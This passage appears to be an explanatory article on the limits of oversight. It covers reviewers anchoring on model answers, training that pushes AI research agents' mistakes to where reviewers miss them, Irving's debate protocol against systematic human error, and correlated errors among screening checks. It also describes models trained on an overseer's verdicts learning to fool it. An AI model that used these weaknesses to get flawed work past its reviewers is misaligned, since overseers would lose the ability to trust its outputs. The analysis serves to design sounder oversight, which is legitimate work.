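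An earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues had seemed more promising, because people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and the model is right 75% of the time on the others. Together they score 40% + 0.6 × 75%, or 85%, even though the person never spots a mistake on an unfamiliar question. This strategy is no better than using the model alone once the model correctly answers every question the person can.

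The transcripts fit this explanation. On factual questions, participants who reached the right answer exchanged fewer messages with the model, 4.5 on average compared with 5.6. This pattern did not appear on questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full.

In another experiment with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, but people who consulted it were right only 69% of the time. Showing them an argument for each possible answer raised their accuracy to 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. These experiments used simple methods, older models and judges without expertise, so they are weak evidence about expert reviewers or longer debates. Still, they suggest that it is risky to count a person's review as an independent check if the person has already seen the model's answer.

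### Mistakes that survive review

A reviewer's catch rate can also fall because the mistakes change. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider AI agents that research how to make their more capable successors safe. They argue that training these agents on human approval will concentrate the remaining mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

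For example, suppose a set of reports contains 90 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. In the simplest case, each round of training removes the mistakes that the reviewers caught and adds no new ones:

| Stage | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Share of all mistakes that reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 82% |
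| After one round | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| After two rounds | 0.9 | 8.1 | 18% |

The reports have improved from 100 mistakes to nine. But someone who still relied on the original catch rate of 82% would expect the next review to miss fewer than two of those nine, when it would actually miss more than seven. The outcome would be worse if training also encouraged new subtle mistakes.

Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why an AI agent's mistakes may be harder to catch than a person's. An agent may make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for deception. It may produce more work than people can review carefully, or use arguments they can't follow.

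Separate pieces of research may also share a hidden flaw. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all support the safety of a new model but rely on the same theory of how such models behave. If each paper had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But if the shared theory has a 10% chance of being false, that chance rises to 10%.

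In many sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the flaw. Their case is theoretical, and the size of the effect in real research agents is unknown. They propose measuring it by having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them.

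### Procedures that avoid the questions people get wrong

Geoffrey Irving of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says a procedure that relies on human answers must handle random and systematic errors differently. Random errors average out if the procedure asks enough times, but if people get certain questions systematically wrong, it must also reach its conclusion through different questions.

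Suppose people are reading a program's code to find out whether it leaks passwords, and they consistently misread one unusual piece of it. Asking ten more people to read the code won't help, but running the program and looking for passwords in its output might help.

Irving studies debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and people settle small questions along the way. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob that it is false. Bob may choose up to a share ε of all possible questions and replace the human answer whenever one comes up. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives any such set of changes. She therefore needs backup arguments that rest on different questions. This resembles defending against a poisoning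 budget, with Bob as the attacker.

Bob could never list every question he wants to mark. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob and asking the copy about each question as it comes up, with random tests to make sure the copy doesn't mark too many.

A harder problem is that ε depends on which questions it is measured over. If people are wrong on 1% of the questions they normally see, a trained debater might steer the debate towards an unusual kind of question that makes up only 0.5% of them. People could then be wrong on every question in the debate, even though their error rate on normal questions is still 1%. Developers can see which questions trained debaters raise, but they would still have to find out how often people answer them correctly.

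Readers of Irving's proposal raised two further objections. Many important questions have no known answers against which to measure ε. The answers relevant to one claim may also be such a tiny share of all answers that Bob can replace every one of them, so Alice loses even when she is right. One suggestion was to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work and then reduce it slightly. That would give as much protection as the task allows, which may be less than safety requires.

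### Screening when good outputs are rare

An overseer with a low error rate can still accept mostly bad outputs. Suppose it screens 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are good, and accepts every good one and 5% of the bad ones. Its Youden's J is 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. But it accepts 495 bad outputs and 100 good ones, so only 17% of the accepted outputs are good.

Now add a second check with the same error rates. If its errors are independent of the overseer's, it accepts only about 25 of the 495 bad outputs, and 80% of what remains is good. If it makes the same errors as the overseer, it accepts all 495 and adds nothing. Most real checks will fall somewhere in between:

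| Share of the 495 bad outputs that the second check accepts | Bad outputs left | Share of accepted outputs that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 25 | 80% |
| 25% | 124 | 45% |
| 50% | 248 | 29% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 495 | 17% |

A second check that accepts 5% of all bad outputs could belong in any row, so its error rate alone isn't enough to tell how much it adds. Nine AI judges can amount to about two independent votes, so the top row, independent errors, is a poor default assumption. A few trusted checks can distinguish the extremes. Of 30 outputs that both checks accepted, about 24 should be good if the errors are independent, but only about five if they are identical.

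### Deciding how much a verdict can settle

The same overseer can be good enough for one purpose and dangerous for another. These questions help to separate the cases:

| Question | The verdict can settle more if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| What is the verdict used for? | It only selects outputs for a further check | Don't use or release an output on this verdict alone |
| How many candidates did the search cover? | It covered a few | Check the highest-scoring outputs separately |
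| Did the verdict shape the outputs? | The model never trained on it | Measure the false positive rate again on current outputs |
| Do the errors repeat? | Different checks fail on different outputs | Use different evidence, since another vote of the same kind won't help |
| What does one missed error cost? | The cost is small and someone can undo the damage | Give every accepted output a trusted check |

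The overseer in the screening example is a poor final authority, because 83% of the outputs it accepts are bad, but it is an excellent first filter. It reduces the number of trusted checks needed to find the 100 good outputs from 10,000 to 595, or from 100 per good output to about six.

Suppose one output in 100,000 is bad but gets the highest possible score. A search that picks the highest-scoring of 100 outputs will include such an output about 0.1% of the time, but a search over a million almost certainly will. A low error rate in an ordinary audit therefore doesn't protect a very large search.

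Suppose training a model on the overseer's verdicts raises the share of good outputs from 1% to 10%, but also teaches the model to fool the overseer, which now accepts 50% of bad outputs instead of 5%. If the overseer accepts every good output, it now accepts 1,000 good and 4,500 bad outputs out of 10,000. The acceptance rate has risen from 6% to 55%, which looks like a large improvement, but the share of accepted outputs that are good has only risen from 17% to 18%. A check not used in training is more likely to keep its original error rate, though it can still miss the same errors as the overseer.

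Using everything that the single overseer accepts is worthwhile only if the benefit of a good output is more than about five times the harm of a bad one. After two independent checks, it is worthwhile as long as the harm is less than about four times the benefit. If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, one bad output outweighs all 100 good ones. Four independent checks would reduce the expected number of bad outputs to 0.06, which would be low enough. But this calculation fails if even one of the 9,900 bad outputs has a flaw that fools all four checks.

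A random sample of 300 outputs for trusted checking would include about 15 that the overseer wrongly accepted. A random sample of 300 accepted outputs would include about 250, so most of the checks should go to accepted outputs when false positives are the main danger. Some should still go to rejected outputs, because a real overseer will also reject good ones, and some to the highest-scoring outputs and to unfamiliar kinds of output.

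The findings on confirmation bias suggest that people who carry out these checks should reach their own answer before they see the model's answer or the overseer's verdict. The proof about partial observation suggests giving them a record that the agent can't edit, such as the full output of every command it ran.
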